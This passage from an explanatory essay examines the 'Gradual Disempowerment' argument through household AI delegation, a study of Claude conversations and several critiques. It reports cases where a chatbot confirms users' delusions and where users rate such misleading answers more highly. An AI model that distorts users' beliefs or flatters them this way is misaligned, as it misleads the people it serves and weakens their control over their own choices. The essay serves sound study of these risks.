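If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software, and people who lose their wages have less to spend. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their people and can more easily ignore them.

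The losses could then spread from one system to another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that let it replace more of them, or to persuade the public to accept their replacement. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of the economy or the state. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy grows. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. It could all happen without any AI system planning it, because each step benefits whoever takes it.

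### What household spending controls

Consumer choice is the most direct link between this argument and the home. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide coffee because people are willing to pay for it. When Marta stops buying a brand that has become too expensive, she gives the seller a very small reason to lower the price.

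A repeat order can weaken that signal. Suppose a packet of coffee costs $2 to supply and sells for $6, and 1,000 customers each buy one a month, so the seller makes $4,000 a month. The seller then raises the price to $7. The table's figures for how many customers leave are invented.

| How customers buy | Customers who leave | Seller's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| They choose a packet in the shop each time | 300 | $3,500 |
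| A repeat order that few of them read | 50 | $4,750 |
| An agent that compares prices each time | 600 | $2,000 |

The price rise pays off only when customers don't check the price. If most households bought this way, sellers would have less reason to care what customers wanted, even though every household could still cancel. But an agent that compares prices would give customers more power than they had in the shop. Delegating a purchase can therefore strengthen or weaken consumer choice, depending on what the software does and whose interests it serves. A seller has less reason to offer an assistant that sends customers elsewhere.

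A preference for low prices is also the easiest to delegate. Marta might avoid a brand because of how it treats its workers, and an agent would ignore this unless she had thought to mention it.

Kulveit and colleagues mention product recommendations as a choice that people have already begun to hand over, but they don't work through a case like this. They suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which would presumably include purchases through Amazon's Auto Buy. A total alone would be hard to interpret, though, because spending by an agent that looks for the best price would count the same as spending by one that keeps buying from the same shop.

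The main risk to consumers in "Gradual Disempowerment" is lost income, which has little to do with delegation. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP. If AI took over most of that work and governments didn't redistribute the proceeds, households would have much less to spend. Marta could choose every packet of coffee herself and still lose her influence over what shops sell. Keeping up her domestic skills would not protect her. Evidence from homes also can't show whether AI will replace paid work.

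### Whether anyone needs the family's labour

The claim that systems serve people because they depend on those people hardly applies inside a home. Neither Henrik nor the daughter earns any money, and the family looks after them anyway. This shows that people who love each other can keep caring for those who aren't economically useful, but it gives little reason to expect the same of employers or tax offices.

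Machines have taken over much domestic labour without making anyone unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues list washing clothes among the narrow tasks that earlier technology automated, and argue that AI is different because it could eventually do nearly all the thinking that people do. The history of washing machines is therefore weak evidence against their argument. A household assistant that plans, chooses and buys is a closer comparison, but the family is still the reason for doing the work.

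One mechanism in "Gradual Disempowerment" has a clear domestic counterpart. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that people will put less effort into learning skills they think AI will soon take over, and that the loss of skill would then make them need AI more. Marta and Joel might see little point in teaching their daughter to plan a week's meals, and the family could lose that skill within a generation even if the assistant turned out to be worse than they had expected. This is a plausible extension of the argument, but nobody has yet measured whether parents behave this way.

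### Why competition matters so much

Competition pushes companies towards AI much harder than it pushes households, as the economic loop in *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrated. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that let AI make decisions quickly, perhaps until they can no longer compete.

This means AI could take over an industry without persuading a single manager to adopt it. Suppose companies run largely by AI start with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while other companies stay the same size. Suppose also that 10% of households let an agent run their home, and that no household changes its mind.

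| Year | Share of the market held by AI-run companies | Share of homes run by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 81% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |

The growth rates are invented, but the difference between the columns doesn't depend on them. Customers and investors move their money from slower companies to faster ones, whereas agents spread through homes only if households want them, and households can stop wanting them. This is the biggest difference between the household pattern and gradual disempowerment.

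Households still compete for some things, such as flats and school places. If automation saves another family five hours a week, and they spend those hours on paid work at $20 an hour, they have about $430 more each month to offer for the flat that Marta and Joel want. Kulveit and colleagues also expect cultural pressure. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it will miss more of their social life. In some areas they may have to use it, much as people often need a lawyer to deal with a court.

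These pressures are real but weaker than the threat of bankruptcy. They would grow if landlords, schools or shops began to deal only with people's AI agents. A household that still refused to use one would then have trouble dealing with them, even if it had lost none of its skills.

### Whether people could reverse it

Most household delegations are easy to cancel, even for a family that has lost the skill and faces some bad months.

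Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of bargaining power. Unlike the loss of a skill, which can come back with practice, this loss would be effectively irreversible, because people would no longer have the means to make anyone listen. Workers whom nobody needs can't threaten to strike. Protest also becomes less effective if the government can predict it and doesn't depend on human police officers, who might refuse an order.

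A disempowered citizen is therefore more like someone who merely lives with the system than like the family member who runs it. If only Joel's account controls the heating, Henrik can know exactly what temperature he wants and still have to persuade Joel to set it. The domestic workers who live with their employers' cameras are in a weaker position, because an employer has less reason than a son to give way. This comparison is a reason to ask who can change a system, as well as who still knows how to do its job.

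### Whether losses spread from one area to another

Marta and Joel's heating, lamp and grocery order all use the same account, so a problem with that account could affect all three. But the heating schedule doesn't make the grocery order harder to cancel. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on a stronger connection, in which power gained in one area helps to win power in another.

If households contribute to gradual disempowerment, they probably do so through the companies that serve them. A company can use the money and data it gets from millions of households to influence the rules that govern their choices. Companies are contesting such rules on a small scale in the disputes over which agents may shop on Amazon, though Amazon's early court defeats show that other institutions can resist a company's influence.

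Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Voters might still keep the state in line, but that depends largely on whether AI-driven media mislead them. Kulveit has since compared reasoning that relies on such remedies to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always under another shell.

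A family that leaves a company's cloud to run its own smart-home software also shifts a burden, because it now relies on the one relative who understands the software. For most homes this is an improvement, since the relative is easier to reach and has no reason to raise the price. Shifting a burden is a mistake only if the person or institution that takes it on is no safer to rely on. Kulveit and his co-authors have good reasons to think that an AI-funded state might be no safer, but they don't show that every such shift must fail.

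### Disempowerment in individual conversations

The best large-scale data on AI and individual control come from chatbot conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

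They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

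Losing a skill is not in itself disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Similarly, Marta could be completely unable to plan a dinner without software and not be disempowered, as long as the family ate the way she wanted it to. She would still be dependent by the removal test. A person can also be disempowered without being dependent, for example if they are misled by a chatbot they could easily do without.

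A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had AI models rate that potential in each conversation from none to severe and look for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| Type | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
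|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | User relies on Claude to decide what is right | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | User hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but many people use chatbots. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

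Little of this concerns household automation. Under the rating scheme, help with low-stakes or technical tasks does not count as distorting action, so a chat about dishwasher tablets would normally get the lowest rating. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Some of the users whom the researchers rated as severely reliant asked Claude about small decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first. But these people also consulted it about medical, legal and family matters, and many were in obvious distress. The study doesn't show whether they began with the small questions, and they may have started asking about everything at once because they were in a crisis.

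### Why a rising trend doesn't show people sliding

Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations about the riskiest topics became more common, but that can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also went up within those topics.

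The researchers sampled different conversations each month and did not follow anyone over time, so this does not show that people gradually surrender control as they get used to AI. Suppose 4% of relationship conversations with people in ordinary circumstances are risky, compared with 20% of those with people in a crisis. If the share of people in a crisis grows from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 5.6% to 8.8% without anyone changing how they use AI.

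Changes in who leaves a rating could have the same effect. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have complained about them, leaving risky conversations as a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months. Sharma and colleagues don't think the data can separate these causes.

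A flat trend would not have been reassuring either, because long-standing users could hand over more each month while cautious newcomers kept the average steady. The chat histories that Cheng and colleagues collected suit this question better because they cover the same people for years.

### Why people may like the riskier answers

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others, for all three types. Ratings were still above average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false. They were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, probably because many of these users had expressed regret.

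This resembles the grocery examples, where a household notices the wrong oat milk but can miss an overpriced order. People soon find out if they regret a message they sent, but they have no reason to complain about a false belief they think is true. If the delegation loop exists, these ratings suggest that results can drive it just by seeming good.

The ratings also matter to the view that companies create the dependence, because developers use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change how common such replies were by much. So this kind of training may not fix the problem, but the test gave little sign that it makes the problem much worse.

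Sharma and colleagues suggest one way personal disempowerment could contribute to social disempowerment. Before people have to compete with AI systems that work alone, they will compete with people who use AI. If those people work faster but let the AI's values replace their own, a growing share of economic and cultural work could stop reflecting what anyone wants. But Sharma and colleagues also think gradual disempowerment could happen without individuals being much disempowered in their sense. Someone can see the world accurately, act on their own values and still have no influence because nobody needs their work.

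### What could slow the process

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In the earlier model of household delegation, the tasks that people drop limit the total. Jedlička objects that the account of society includes no similar limit.

Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers have gone on strike for limits on the use of AI. According to reactance theory in psychology, people who feel someone is taking away a freedom become motivated to win it back. Laws and institutions also differ, so what happens in the United States may not happen in Europe or China.

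Household abandonment could be another example of such a brake, although Jedlička doesn't discuss it. The retirement-community resident who avoided Alexa to stay independent fits the theory of reactance well. Most of the others stopped because the speaker was annoying or had little to offer, and they could return for a better product. Quitting is also much easier at home than at work. Abigail Barnes could put her speaker in a drawer, but an employee can't do that with the software that schedules their shifts. Employees would have to act together to change that, and data on abandoned speakers are little help in predicting whether they would.

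The criticism is also slightly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and elections, but argue that AI will make them less effective. The disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance may succeed while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, but it may not if people wait until they are poor or powerless.

Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. A failed revolt might even make the existing order more secure. The critique gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but much weaker reasons to expect a good outcome.

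### Whether AI systems would have to work together

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in his February 2025 Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?* He called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was far from convinced, and asked when humans had ever been in control. He expects many different people to own AI systems, which will check each other. He argues that an individual has almost no power against a society united against them, with or without AI, but that societies rarely unite this way because people seldom collude that well. He sees no real argument that AI systems will collude against humans either, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is much more likely.

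Kulveit and colleagues don't think gradual disempowerment requires collusion. Marta's neighbours could force the local shop to close by switching to deliveries, without conspiring against it. A thousand companies could likewise each replace their staff with AI without discussing it, and competition would speed this up. Checks and balances stop one company from controlling everything, but they don't guarantee that any company needs people.

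Cowen's point about ownership is harder to dismiss. If ordinary people owned much of the AI, they would receive income from it after losing their wages, and could still decide what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument that ownership alone may not be enough, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. The example is a fair warning that owners can lose relative power, but the aristocrats did not starve, so it supports the milder outcome better than the catastrophic one.

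The question of whether humans were ever in control also applies to the home. Marta has never controlled the price of coffee, but she has a tiny influence on it, which matters because millions of other people have it too. Gradual disempowerment requires only that people have some influence to lose, even if they never had full control.

### Whether the decline came first

One writer argued in 2026 that Kulveit and colleagues assume people's skills and institutions are healthier at the start than they are. If both were already getting worse, that decline could partly explain dependence on AI, and the dependence could then grow faster. In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions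 from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost.

Danaher was bad at budgeting before a bank's software began to help. A researcher who found that people with budgeting apps are worse at budgeting might blame the apps, even if their weak skills came first. The subtraction in the removal test guards against this mistake.

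It is less clear what the evidence means for society, because a reading test doesn't measure whether people can govern themselves and both examples are American. If voting was already a weak form of control, as Gilens and Page's finding suggests, ordinary people may owe more of their influence to being needed by employers and governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that influence. Limited voter control would therefore weaken their first premise but make their conclusion more worrying.

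### How experts rate the loss of human agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. In this Delphi study, the experts answered in several rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's answers and reasons. One risk, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce people's control over their lives. Of the experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk.

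The experts considered five risks most severe: dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. Loss of agency was not among them, but the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming that governments and companies made practical efforts to prevent it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

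The survey divided the parts of gradual disempowerment among several categories, so its ranking doesn't assess gradual disempowerment as a whole. Competition and the centralization of power, both near the top, are central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Five years is also a short time for a gradual process. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture a catastrophe caused by an attack than one caused by slow social change.

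The probabilities may also be too high. The experts rated the severity of risks only in their own areas, where they may be especially worried, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than their colleagues. In earlier research, specialists rated extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records did.

The category closest to Marta and Joel's situation was "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes relying on AI so heavily that it compromises a person's autonomy. It ranked 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts, including those with other specialties, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may seem more prominent to people outside the field, or that the experts cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture.
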